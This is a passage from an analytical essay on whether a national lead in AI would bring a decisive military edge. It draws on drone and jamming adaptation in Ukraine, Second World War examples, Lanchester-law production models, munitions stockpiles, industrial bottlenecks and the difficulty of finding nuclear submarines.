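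Some people expect the quicker side in this cycle to win the war. Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues (2025) write in *Offset-X Evolved*, an American think tank report, that "the fastest learner, iterator, and adaptor wins". They also accept that many innovations no longer give a lasting advantage, so the quicker side would have to win through a series of short-lived advantages.

### A simple model

Suppose two countries, A and B, each introduce a new weapon every six months. A needs two months to counter each of B's weapons, and B needs four months to counter each of A's. A's weapons therefore work for four months out of every six, and B's work for two.

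Whether A's advantage builds up depends on how fast each side replaces its losses. Suppose a working weapon destroys five enemy vehicles a month. In six months, A destroys 20 vehicles and B destroys 10. If each country builds 20 vehicles in that time, both can replace everything they lose, and A is no closer to winning after five years. If each builds only 10, A's force stays the same size while B's shrinks by 10 every six months. If B started with 100 vehicles, it would have none left after five years.

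The model also assumes that each side has enough of its new weapon from the first day. If both need three months to make enough, and the enemy starts work on a countermeasure as soon as it sees the first weapon, A has only one month out of six with enough weapons and no countermeasure against them, and B has none.

AI could shrink A's lead as well as widen it. If AI halves the time both sides need for countermeasures but new weapons still take six months, A's weapons work a third of the time and B's work a sixth of the time. A then destroys only five more vehicles than B every six months, instead of ten.

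A does much better if it can introduce weapons faster than B can counter them. Suppose A introduces a new weapon every month, while B still needs four months to counter each one and can work on only one at a time. After a year, B has countered three of the twelve weapons and the other nine still work. No single weapon has to last long for A to keep its edge. B's best hope is a countermeasure that works against many weapons at once, such as moving its troops underground or killing the people who operate A's weapons.

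### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced the fastest such race on record between two large armies. Drone expert Samuel Bendett, cited by the think tank CEPA, concluded that the two sides were developing new drones and defences every two weeks to three months. Most of these changes are small, such as a switch of radio frequency, and larger ones have taken longer.

*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) traces the contest from spring 2022, when Ukrainian soldiers used commercial drones to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometres away. Russia responded with truck-mounted jammers, which drown out the radio link between a drone and its pilot. By autumn, Ukraine had added signal amplifiers, separate antennas and extra batteries, and its drones could fly 10.5 kilometres.

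In early 2023 both armies began using first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target while watching video from the drone's camera. Jammers then shrank from truck-mounted systems to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms that soldiers could carry. Each side listened for the frequencies the other's drones used and jammed them, so pilots changed frequency or hopped rapidly between several.

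Fibre-optic drones have no radio signal to jam, because they trail a thin cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands. However, they are heavier, slower and harder to fly. Ukraine began experimenting with them in 2022 but struggled to make many. Russia saw the idea and increased production from November 2024, and according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor it was still ahead in volume in September 2025. Ukraine had a lead of up to two years, but Russia was the first to make much use of them.

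Ukraine has since caught up in at least part of its forces. Cable-guided drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones its National Guard uses, up from about 20 per cent (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*).

Jamming has also become less effective against larger weapons. Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) attributes the improvement to better satellite navigation equipment. Ukraine had already begun sending false coordinates instead of simply drowning out the signal.

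The share of drones that jamming stops is hard to determine. RUSI's figure of 60 to 80 per cent for how many of Ukraine's explosive drones fail includes technical faults and pilots' mistakes as well as jamming.

### AI terminal guidance

Jamming is most effective near the target, where the enemy's jammers are close and the pilot's signal is weak. With AI terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen and software steers the drone for the last stretch, even if the link breaks. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn) reports that Ukraine's TFL-1 guidance system works this way. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reports that, as of June 2026, pilots still flew the drones by hand until that last stretch.

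CSIS estimated in 2025 that such software could raise the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A unit uses about seven drones per hit at a 15 per cent hit rate and about 1.3 at 75 per cent. This would be a fivefold edge from software small enough to run on a cheap drone. The CSIS estimate did not come from a controlled test. Kostiuk and colleagues say only that simple aiming software raised hit rates against moving vehicles and dug-in positions.

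Even a fivefold edge of this kind has not let either side rout the other. The enemy can reduce it without equally good software. A net over a road or a shotgun can stop a drone whether a pilot or a computer is steering it, and an army can also attack the pilots before they launch their drones.

The American-made Hornet drone may have given Ukraine a longer-lasting edge. It can strike vehicles 150 kilometres or more behind the front. Russian military bloggers complained that jamming did not work against it, which they attributed to its AI and its link to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) cites one blogger who doubted that Russia could adapt within six to twelve months, because it would need many more radars, interceptors and mobile teams. Eric Schmidt owns the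 company behind the Hornet and chairs the think tank that published *Offset-X Evolved*.

Russian officials said they first saw the Hornet in March 2026. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine doubles hits on Russian missile launchers, ramping up mid-range strikes* that Ukraine was still increasing its strikes at these distances in late November. Ukraine's edge in such strikes has therefore lasted at least eight months, but it also uses other drones for them, so it is unclear how much the Hornet contributed.

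### Interceptors and jet drones

Russia also attacks Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, long-range drones of Iranian design. Ukraine's cheapest defence against them is the interceptor drone, which chases a Shahed and destroys it in the air. One model, the Sting, costs about $2,300, while a basic Shahed costs at least $35,000. Ukraine used interceptors in combat in 2025 and in large numbers from early 2026. On 13 and 14 May it stopped 94 per cent of 1,567 attacking drones, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister credited interceptors with stopping about 30 per cent of the attackers.

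Russia then switched to jet-powered Shaheds, which can fly at up to 600 kilometres an hour and are hard for interceptors to catch. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) counts about 350 launches in June and 1,500 in July, and says that Ukraine's leaders failed to anticipate the change. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 2, 2026* (Critical Threats, 2026) puts the interception rate for jet-powered drones that summer at 50 to 60 per cent.

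By late November the rate had risen to 77 per cent. Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, concludes that Ukraine had eroded much of Russia's advantage by the time Russian factories had expanded production. But the number of jets that got through tells a different story:

| Period | Jets launched | Share stopped | Jets not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | About 1,500 | 50–60% | 600–750 |
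| October 2026 | About 3,900 | 66% | About 1,300 |
| 22–28 November 2026 | 1,126 in a week | 77% | 255 (about 1,100 a month) |

The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* reports that Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of 6,473 Shaheds, including 66 per cent of the jet-powered ones and 89 per cent of the others. Those figures imply that Russia launched about 3,900 jets that month. The table relies mostly on Ukrainian military figures, and a drone that gets past the defences may still miss its target. Even so, more jets seem to have got through in the autumn than in July, because Russia increased production faster than Ukraine improved its defences.

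Russia also gained a stockpile that outlasted the summer's high success rate. Critical Threats reports that because each jet did more damage, Russia could launch fewer drones and save the rest for the winter. The model requires this kind of carry-over.

Results from one day or one unit can make a countermeasure look better than it is. The Ukrainian air force reported stopping a record 84 per cent of Russian jet-powered Shahed drones on 30 September, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*, but the October average was 18 percentage points lower.

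### What AI can speed up

AI shortens some steps of the adaptation cycle far more than others. Suppose a countermeasure takes 90 days: 15 to recognise the new weapon, 15 to design a response, 10 to test it in the field, 35 to manufacture it and 15 to train soldiers. If AI does the first two steps ten times faster, the total falls only to 63 days. If the countermeasure is a software update that needs no manufacturing or training, the same speedup cuts the total from 40 days to 13.

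A lead in AI should therefore matter most when software alone can solve the problem. An AI could compare thousands of videos of failed attacks, find that drones lose their signal near a certain type of vehicle, and test new frequency patterns in a simulation. Ukraine already collects much of the data this would need. Since August 2025, all its units have had to use Delta, a program that combines drone video with reports from other sensors.

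Better software does not fix a shortage of parts. The price of a 50-kilometre spool of fibre-optic cable has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, seven times the price of a cheap radio-controlled drone. The increase has made it harder for Russian units to use drones guided by cable in large numbers.

Training people also takes time. Kostiuk and colleagues say the biggest lesson Ukraine has drawn from the war is to train people early, because training cannot be shortened. A Ukrainian drone operator told The Kyiv Independent that Russia tried to recruit students as drone pilots but got only 16 per cent of its target in four months.

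In *With Kyiv's air defense crews as they race to keep up* (Moroziuk, 2026), a machine gunner defending the city said he had about five seconds to fire at a target, and that judging how far ahead of it to aim took repeated practice. An AI gunsight could make that calculation for a beginner, but Ukraine would still have to build the sights, test them and fit them to its guns.

### Did either side gain a lasting lead?

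The advantage in drones has changed hands, or at least narrowed and widened again, about once a year. In 2025 an elite Russian drone unit called Rubikon disrupted Ukrainian supply routes well behind the front and helped Russia take the city of Pokrovsk after a 22-month campaign. Ukraine began hunting Rubikon's pilots in August 2025. Russia also expanded the unit quickly, which probably lowered the quality of its recruits. By early 2026 Rubikon was much less effective.

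Ukraine then moved ahead. In April 2026 a Ukrainian official said the country had 1.3 strike drones for every Russian one. Russia captured an average of 2.9 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2026, compared with 9.8 a year earlier. But the Institute for the Study of War called Ukraine's advantage in mid-range strikes "not permanent", and judged that neither army could yet break through and advance deep into the other's territory.

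Russia may not be replacing all of its losses. Ukraine's defence minister claimed that Ukraine had killed or seriously wounded about 35,000 Russian soldiers in April, and a Ukrainian government project estimated that Russia was recruiting about 940 soldiers a day, or 28,000 a month. Vladimir Putin said in 2025 that Russia had more than 700,000 troops at the front, so a shortfall of 7,000 a month would shrink that force by about 12 per cent in a year. Both estimates come from Ukraine, and some of the wounded will return to duty. If the estimates are roughly right, faster adaptation has helped Ukraine wear Russia down, but far too slowly to be a decisive military advantage.

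### Copying, captured drones and shared suppliers

Imitation has helped keep the gap between Russia and Ukraine small. Each side can take apart enemy drones that crash or fail to explode, and Kostiuk and colleagues describe both as racing to copy each other's inventions. Militarnyi's *Russians Begin Using Upyr-PVO Drones to Intercept Ukrainian Long-Range UAVs* (2026) reports that Russia first used its Upyr-PVO interceptor drone in combat in November 2026, to repel a large Ukrainian long-range attack. Ukraine had begun using interceptors on a large scale less than a year earlier.

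A military that is slower to invent can still do well by copying on a large scale. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Russia as slower to innovate than Ukraine but able to deploy a proven idea in large numbers, as it did with fibre-optic drones.

The Russian and Ukrainian armies also both import most of their fibre-optic cable from China, often from the same suppliers. Ukrainian intelligence found 93 foreign-made electronic components in Russia's new Geran-5 jet drone, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*. Neither side can keep a lead in motors or chips for long when both can order the same ones.

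Starlink is an exception. On 1 February 2026 SpaceX cut off Russian forces that had been using it, and Russia had nothing comparable to replace it with. The Institute for the Study of War thinks the loss helped Ukraine's attacks that winter but was not their main cause, because Ukraine had already planned them. Ukraine also depends on SpaceX, and Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that restrictions on American satellite services later exposed that dependence.

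In a war between the United States and China, each side might find it harder to copy the other's weapons. An enemy can take apart a captured drone, but it can't recover an AI model that runs in a distant data centre. The two countries might also stop selling each other parts. However, rivals can copy an idea without having a sample of the weapon. The Atlantic Council mentions reports that China's army, which has not fought in Ukraine, is already adopting fibre-optic drones.

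### Radar and foil in 1943

The same pattern appeared in the air war over Germany. By 1942 Britain had a countermeasure to German radar, strips of foil code-named Window that filled radar screens with false echoes. Britain waited more than a year to use them because Germany could easily copy the idea. Germany had invented the same thing and was keeping it secret for the same reason.

Britain first dropped the strips over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943 and lost 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent in earlier raids on the city. German fighter pilots soon learned to look for bombers by the light of fires and searchlights, while ground controllers broadcast the bombers' general position. On 17 August Britain lost 40 of the 596 bombers it sent to Peenemünde, or 6.7 per cent.

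Germany then introduced an airborne radar that the existing strips did not affect. In March 1944 Britain lost 95 of 795 bombers, or 12 per cent, on a raid against Nuremberg. That July a German crew landed by mistake at an English airfield in an aircraft carrying the new radar, and British scientists soon found a way to jam it. Losses on single raids are only a rough measure of Window's effect, and moonlight helped the German fighters over both Peenemünde and Nuremberg. But Window seems to have kept its full effect for less than a month.

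That was long enough for Britain to burn down much of Hamburg and kill tens of thousands of people. Germany fought on for almost two more years. The harm lasted, as the model requires, but it was not enough to end the war before Germany adapted.

Britain also had enough foil on the first night to protect a whole bomber force. A country with an AI lead could similarly stockpile several new weapons in secret and use them all at once. If it could win in three weeks, a countermeasure that takes two months would come too late. But secrecy would also mean that the leader learned how its weapons performed against a real enemy only after the war had started. The weapons might do far worse than in tests, as the Sparrow missile did over Vietnam.

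## Numbers and industrial production against quality

The argument's fourth premise is that a rival cannot offset the leader's edge with numbers, whether from existing stocks or faster production. Britain had enough foil strips, but Germany never had enough of its best new weapon, the Me 262, the first jet fighter to see combat.

### The Me 262

The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) uses Germany's Me 262 jet fighter as an example. *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, ScienceBlog's summary of the report, puts the jet at roughly nine times the lethality of the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller fighter. Under Lanchester's square law, a ninefold edge in lethality makes up for being outnumbered by only 3 to 1 (√9). American sorties outnumbered German ones by more than 15 to 1, so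 the jet would have had to be more than 225 (15²) times as lethal as the Mustang to make up the difference.

On 18 March 1945, 37 Me 262 jets attacked 1,221 bombers and 632 escorting fighters on their way to Berlin. The jets shot down 12 bombers and one fighter and lost three of their own, a ratio of more than 4 to 1. The square law describes this fight badly, because the jets were fast enough to attack the bombers while avoiding most of the escorts. But they shot down only 1 per cent of the bombers, and nearly all the others reached the city.

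Germany built about 1,430 Me 262 jet fighters but probably never had more than about 200 ready to fight at any one time. Its factories made more than three times as many Fw 190 fighters in 1944 as in 1943, so production was not the main problem. But from March to May 1944 Germany lost about a fifth of its fighter pilots every month, and Allied bombing cut its output of aviation fuel by more than 90 per cent between April and September. The jets' engines often wore out after 10 to 25 hours. Allied fighters also patrolled near the jets' airfields to catch them while they were slow, and destroyed others on the ground.

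AI would end the shortage of pilots, since a country can copy software into every aircraft it builds. The country would still need fuel and engines, and its aircraft would still be vulnerable on the ground.

### RAND's four competitions

Burdette and colleagues divided warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They asked how each would change if AI made thinking plentiful. They did not simulate a future war, and they call the result a preliminary assessment.

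In ScienceBlog's illustration of the first contest, 950 simple drones beat 300 autonomous fighters that are nine times as lethal. Under the square law, the fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left. They would lose if there were fewer than 900 of them. Under the linear law, the fighters would win with 194 aircraft left.

A ninefold edge in lethality gives a loss-exchange ratio of 9 to 1 only while the two sides have equal numbers. At 300 against 950, the fighters start out destroying fewer than three drones for each aircraft they lose, and the ratio gets worse from there. ScienceBlog overstates the ratio when it describes these fighters as killing nine enemies for each one they lose, because at that rate they could destroy all 950 drones and lose only about 106 aircraft.

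The RAND researchers think AI makes the larger force affordable. They estimate that a J-20, China's crewed stealth fighter, costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. The robotic fighter needs no ejection seat or pilot training, and an air force could store it for years like a missile. If the crewed jet is nine times as good, matching a force of jets under the square law takes three drones per jet, which cost 3/4.7, or 64 per cent, as much as the jet. Under the linear law it takes nine, which cost almost twice as much as the jet. Air campaigns have not followed the square law, so the saving is far from certain. It would also disappear if the air force kept adding expensive sensors to its drones, which the researchers warn against.

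They also suggest that 9 to 1 may be about the best edge any side can get against a sophisticated opponent. If they are right, an AI lead could not make up for being outnumbered by much more than 3 to 1 in a square-law fight. But this limit comes from past wars between countries at similar stages of technology, and Aschenbrenner's argument is about a much wider gap.

The researchers expect AI to make military forces harder to find. An army could use software to coordinate decoys, send false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. One of the researchers' reasons is that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. But computers find good answers to many NP-hard problems, such as planning delivery routes, so this limit is weaker than it sounds. Their better reason is that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse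 information it doesn't have.

They expect armies to keep the usual compromise on command, in which senior officers set goals and local units choose how to reach them, because each level knows things the other doesn't. In cyberspace, they think AI could help defenders most by writing software with fewer flaws, although attackers could then target the AI that guards a network.

Burdette and colleagues conclude that the US military should look for ways to use AI in "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". According to ScienceBlog, they think the side that reorganises best might gain the advantage, even if its rival has the better algorithm. In that case, a country eight months ahead in AI could lose to one more willing to buy thousands of aircraft and accept losing many of them.

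### Adding production to the equations

Lanchester's basic equations describe two isolated forces that receive no reinforcements, as *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes. In a long war, however, new weapons arrive every month.

Suppose a leader and a rival each start with 1,000 aircraft. The leader destroys three aircraft for each one it loses, but it builds only 75 a month and the rival builds 300. The result depends on how intense the fighting is:

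| Leader's monthly losses | Rival's monthly losses | Change in leader's force | Change in rival's force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | +25 | +150 | Both grow, the rival faster |
| 100 | 300 | −25 | 0 | Leader runs out after 40 months |
| 200 | 600 | −125 | −300 | Rival runs out after about 3 months |

So a side that loses three aircraft for each one it destroys can outlast an opponent it outbuilds four to one, if the war is slow enough for new production to affect the outcome. The example assumes that the loss ratio never changes, that every new aircraft comes with fuel, missiles and a human or automated pilot, that the factories survive, and that neither government gives up. It also assumes that both sides start with the same number of aircraft, which favors the leader. A rival that had been building four times as many aircraft for years might start with 4,000. In the fastest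 war, its aircraft would then last 13 months, while the leader's would run out after eight.

With P_A and P_B for monthly production, the square-law equations become:

dA/dt = P_A − bB and dB/dt = P_B − aA

Side A wins if:

√a × (A₀ + P_A × τ) > √b × (B₀ + P_B × τ), where τ = 1/√(ab)

Here τ is roughly the time an average aircraft takes to destroy one enemy aircraft. Whatever a side builds in that time counts as if it had been there from the first day. With the starting forces and output in the table, a leader with a ninefold edge wins if τ is under about 27 months, while a leader with a 20 per cent edge wins only if τ is under about two weeks. A small edge could therefore win a war in which aircraft are destroyed very quickly, but in a slower war the opponent's production would outweigh it.

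The leader can avoid this result by using its edge to attack whatever the rival needs to keep its weapons in action. Although the Allies could not stop Germany from building more fighters in 1944, they could cut off the fuel. Destroying a missile launcher similarly prevents all the launches it would have made later.

### Precise mass

Horowitz and Kahn (2026), in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, use the term "precise mass" for large numbers of low-cost, increasingly autonomous weapons with accurate guidance. Armies once had to choose between accuracy and numbers. In the Second World War, fewer than 20 per cent of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of their targets, according to Horowitz and Schwartz (2024), in *Stealth and Scale*. Guided missiles later improved accuracy but cost too much to buy in huge numbers.

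An American JASSM cruise missile costs up to $2 million, which would pay for 57 Shahed drones at $35,000 each. If defenders shot down 80 per cent of the drones, 11 would still get through. Their small warheads could wreck radars and fuel tanks all over an airbase, but they could not break into a deep bunker.

Stopping attack drones can cost far more than building them. The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. A defender who fires a $4 million Patriot interceptor at a $35,000 Shahed spends about $114 for each dollar of drone. If one of Ukraine's $2,300 Sting interceptors shoots down the drone instead, the defender spends about 7 cents. Cheap drones therefore give the attacker an advantage only until the defender has enough cheap interceptors.

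Many countries did not have enough interceptors in March 2026. By the third day of the war with Iran, the United Arab Emirates had reported attacks by 689 drones and 174 ballistic missiles. Firing one Patriot interceptor at each drone would have used more than the roughly 600 that the American company Lockheed Martin made in all of 2025.

Precise mass probably reduces the value of a lead in the most advanced AI. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that AI's military value depends on whether it makes an enemy's most valuable equipment cheaper to destroy. It also argues that fairly simple models can guide the weapons that do this. A country eight months behind in the largest models may have all the software such weapons need.

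Better software could still make the same number of drones more effective. Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, argues that swarms can restore the offence if commanders have a clear plan for using them. Suppose a ship can stop 20 drones a minute. It would defeat 100 drones that arrived evenly over ten minutes, but if software made them all arrive within one minute, 80 would get through. A rival with adequate software could do the same.

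The evidence from Ukraine may not apply to other wars. An article in Foreign Affairs argues that small drones have succeeded there because neither side controls the air and both lost so much armour early on that they now fight mostly with small groups of infantry. A drone with a range of 20 kilometres is useful to soldiers defending a beach in Taiwan, but an American force would first have to carry it across the Pacific. Horowitz and Schwartz themselves expect cheap weapons to complement expensive ones, because a swarm can't destroy a submarine or stealth aircraft that it can't find.

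### What the main powers can build

Ukraine and Russia build cheap drones on a scale that no country had attempted before this war. Zelensky says Ukraine produces 10 million drones a year, and the country aims to double that figure (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Most of these are small, short-range drones. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day, or roughly 110,000 a year, and plans to reach 1,000 a day (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia*, 2026).

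Russia has set the same target of 1,000 a day for the Geran-2, its version of the Shahed. By Ukraine's count it launched about 209 Shahed-type drones a day in October, so it is either building a large stockpile or falling well short of the target.

China publishes no figures for its missile output, but its civilian industry gives an idea of what it could build. Chinese companies make most of the world's small commercial drones. In a slide that became public in 2023, US naval intelligence estimated that China's shipbuilding capacity was more than 200 times America's, although most of that capacity is for merchant ships. In 2024 the Pentagon counted more than 370 ships and submarines in China's navy. The US Navy had just under 300, but they were larger on average.

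The United States has concentrated on expensive weapons. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that it spends less than 0.5 per cent of its defence budget on precise mass. It copied the Shahed in about 18 months and used the copy, LUCAS, against Iran, but its capacity to produce LUCAS is unclear.

The war with Iran used up American missiles much faster than factories could replace them. The table gives figures for the first 39 days, mostly from Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* and Army Times' *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore*. The data on Patriot losses comes from Small Wars Journal.

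| Weapon | Used in 39 days | Recent output per year | Planned capacity per year | US stock recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk cruise missile | More than 1,000 | Fewer than 200 | More than 1,000 | Late 2030 |
| THAAD missile interceptor | Up to 290 | 96 | 400 | End of 2029 |
| Patriot interceptor (newest type) | 1,060–1,430 | About 650, half for allies | 2,000 | After May 2029 |
| JASSM cruise missile | More than 1,100 | Nearly 500 bought | Already near its maximum | Within about a year |

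The United States thus fired at least five years' output of Tomahawks in less than six weeks. It had already used about a quarter of its THAAD interceptors in the 12-day war of June 2025, according to Jewish Insider's *As Iran war depletes U.S. missile stocks, experts warn deterrence is at risk* (2026). The recovery dates are estimates because stock sizes are secret, and fighting after the first 39 days may have delayed recovery.

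Congress has been willing to pay, and Park writes that "the problem today isn't money; it's time." The Tomahawks in the 2027 budget take 34 months to produce and should start to arrive in March 2030. If a country with an eight-month lead in AI ordered such missiles today, its rival would reach that country's current level of AI more than two years before the first delivery.

New weapons are also scarce at first, however good they are. The United States had only 90 of its new Precision Strike Missiles when the war began, and Small Wars Journal (2026) estimates that it used between 40 and 70 of them. A weapon based on an AI discovery would probably start out just as scarce.

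Simple weapons are much quicker to mass-produce. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that Ukraine's procurement agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. A leader in a hurry would do better to put its AI into weapons that its factories can already make.

### Turning an AI lead into factories

Aschenbrenner argues that the leader would soon have an advantage in numbers as well as quality, because robots would build its weapons. Davidson similarly thinks a leading economy could outgrow all the others if AI and robots did the work.

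The cheapest gain might come from existing factories. Park writes that the Pentagon's standard production rate is based on one eight-hour shift, five days a week. Robots working all 168 hours of the week could in principle raise output to 4.2 times that rate without new machine tools. That would overcome a rival's four-to-one advantage if the machines could withstand the extra use, every parts supplier did the same, and the rival did not.

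Growth beyond that is slower. Suppose robots let the leader's arms output grow by 50 per cent a year, which fits Aschenbrenner's estimate of tens of per cent for the whole economy. If the rival starts growing just as fast eight months later, the head start raises the leader's output relative to the rival's by a factor of only 1.3. A rival that began with four times the leader's output would still build three times as much. To draw level, the leader would need either a head start of almost three and a half years, or the same eight months with output doubling every four months.

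American factories built about 19,000 military aircraft in 1941 and 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled roughly every 16 months. Those aircraft were much simpler than modern ones. According to National Defense University's *Aerial Mass for Strategic Competition* (2022), a similar surge is highly unlikely today because of limits on tools, technology, training and policy. Good enough robots could remove the limit on training, and AI might speed up the design of new tools.

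But the scarcest input limits the output of the whole factory. If robots can assemble ten times as many missiles while the supply of explosive rises by 20 per cent, the country gets 20 per cent more missiles. Several inputs could hold a leader back:

- **Machine tools.** China makes more of the machines that cut and shape metal than any other country, and many of the most precise ones come from Japan and Germany. A robot factory needs them before it can make more robots.
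- **Explosives.** The United States stopped making TNT in 1986. In 2024 it ordered a new plant, which is due to open in 2028. Chemists have known how to make TNT since the nineteenth century, so the delay has nothing to do with a lack of scientific knowledge.
- **Chips.** Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A war over the island could cut off the leader's supply just when it wanted to run more AI and build more robots.
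- **Minerals.** China refines about 90 per cent of the rare earth metals that go into strong magnets for motors and missile fins. When it restricted exports in 2025, some foreign car factories had to stop work within weeks.
- **Energy.** China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. New power lines and large transformers often take years to arrive.

AI might find ways around some of these shortages. It could design a motor that needs no rare earths, or adapt a missile to use an explosive the country already makes in bulk. Engineers would still have to test the new design, and qualifying a changed part for use in a weapon can take months. The leader would benefit most if it found substitutes in peacetime and stockpiled whatever it could not replace.

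### When the AI leader is not the industrial leader

The United States leads in AI, while China has far more factories. Both could use AI to increase production, but the same percentage increase adds more units to the larger industry. Suppose the American arms industry can make 100 units a month and the Chinese industry 400. If AI raises American output by 50 per cent and somewhat older AI raises Chinese output by 40 per cent, the United States makes 150 units a month and China 560. Chinese output falls from 4 times American output to about 3.7 times, but the gap grows from 300 units a month to 410.

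China also has more robots to put its AI into. In 2024 its factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots, more than half of the world total and over eight times as many as American factories. American institutions may also be slow to use American software. Ruzic (2026) argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that the United States has difficulty adapting to military AI for institutional reasons, not technological ones.

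In a war between the United States and China, the United States would therefore have good reason to seek a quick victory, and China to hold out. The defence analyst Peter Layton sets out the case that a long war would favour China, because American industry could not quickly replace its losses and the American technological advantage would shrink over time. He cites a RAND study of the lessons China has drawn from Ukraine, so the argument may partly reflect the views of Chinese strategists.

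Factories would matter less in a short war at sea. A large warship takes years to build, so both navies would fight mainly with the ships they had on the first day. China's shipyards would have enlarged its fleet before the war, but during it they would mostly repair damage. Missiles could run out within weeks, as they nearly did for some Gulf states, and the side that had stockpiled them in peacetime would have the advantage whichever country had the better AI.

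The United States could also draw on its allies' industry. South Korea and Japan are the largest shipbuilders after China, and Japan and Germany could supply machine tools. But Korean and Japanese shipyards are within range of Chinese missiles, and both countries would have to decide whether to join the war.

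## Finding and destroying a rival's nuclear forces

The argument's fifth premise is that a rival's nuclear weapons do not cancel the leader's edge. To disarm the rival, the leader would have to carry out a counterforce strike, attacking the rival's nuclear weapons before it can use them.

The rival relies on its second-strike capability, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating effect. The largest nuclear powers spread their weapons over several kinds of launcher, because each kind has a different weakness:

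| Force | What protects it | How an attacker could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Thick concrete, and the option of firing before the attack arrives | Accurate warheads that arrive before the order to fire |
| Missiles on trucks | Movement and concealment | Hitting them in their garrisons, or tracking them on the road |
| Bombers | Taking off on warning | Destroying their airfields quickly, or shooting them down on the way |
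| Submarines | The sea | Sinking them in port, or finding and following them at sea |

Better accuracy makes silos more vulnerable but doesn't help against a submarine the attacker cannot find. Faster or lower-flying weapons mainly threaten silos and bombers, because they shorten the warning. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, calculate that a US president would have about 14 minutes to decide after radar confirmed an ordinary missile attack on US silos. The president would have at most 2 minutes if the attack used hypersonic gliders, which fly too low for distant radars to detect early. The United States could regain most of that time by accepting confirmation from satellites alone.

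An attacker has far fewer hidden targets to find if it strikes without warning. Russia and China normally keep their missile trucks in garrisons, and most countries have only some of their submarines at sea. In a crisis the trucks and submarines would leave their bases, and the attacker would have to find them all. Pimpale therefore considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind.

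### Why 95 per cent is not enough

If an attacker destroys each of n targets with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one target survives is 1 − pⁿ. If a rival has 10 submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance that at least one survives is about 40 per cent. With 100 missile trucks and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, it is about 63 per cent. If the rival has both, the chance that at least one submarine or truck survives is about 78 per cent.

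Missing even one submarine or missile truck can be a disaster for the attacker. An American Ohio-class submarine carries at least 20 missiles, each able to carry several warheads. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all of a rival's 10 submarines, an attacker would need to succeed 99.5 per cent of the time against each one. If the rival instead had 100 missile trucks, the attacker would need to succeed 99.95 per cent of the time against each truck.

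Even the boldest public claims for AI fall short of this. Asia Times mentions Chinese articles that credit an AI system with cutting a submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Two RUSI analysts replied that such a system would need layers of connected sensors and presumably a great deal of data on the target submarines. If the claim were true, a fleet of ten would still have a 40 per cent chance of keeping at least one submarine. A surprise attack that caught seven of the ten in port, where the attacker was certain to destroy them, would cut that chance to 14 per cent.

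But the outcomes may not be independent. Submarines of the same class make similar sounds, and one breakthrough in sensing could expose them all. Suppose a new sensor has a 95 per cent chance of revealing every submarine and a 5 per cent chance of revealing none. Each submarine is as likely to be destroyed as before, but the chance that any survives drops from 40 per cent to 5. However, if the sensor fails, all ten survive, whereas independent outcomes would rarely leave more than one.

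An attacker could test a submarine-tracking sensor in peacetime by checking whether the submarines return to port when predicted. But it could not be sure the sensor would work in a war, because the rival might save its best decoys and jammers until then.

### Listening for submarines

Navies find submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar only listens, so it does not reveal the hunter, but it gives the direction of a sound and not its distance. Modern submarines are also very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites a Chinese estimate that American sonar towed behind a ship in the Miyako Strait, north-east of Taiwan, would hear a slow submarine at between 1 and 6 kilometres, and a fast one at up to 49.

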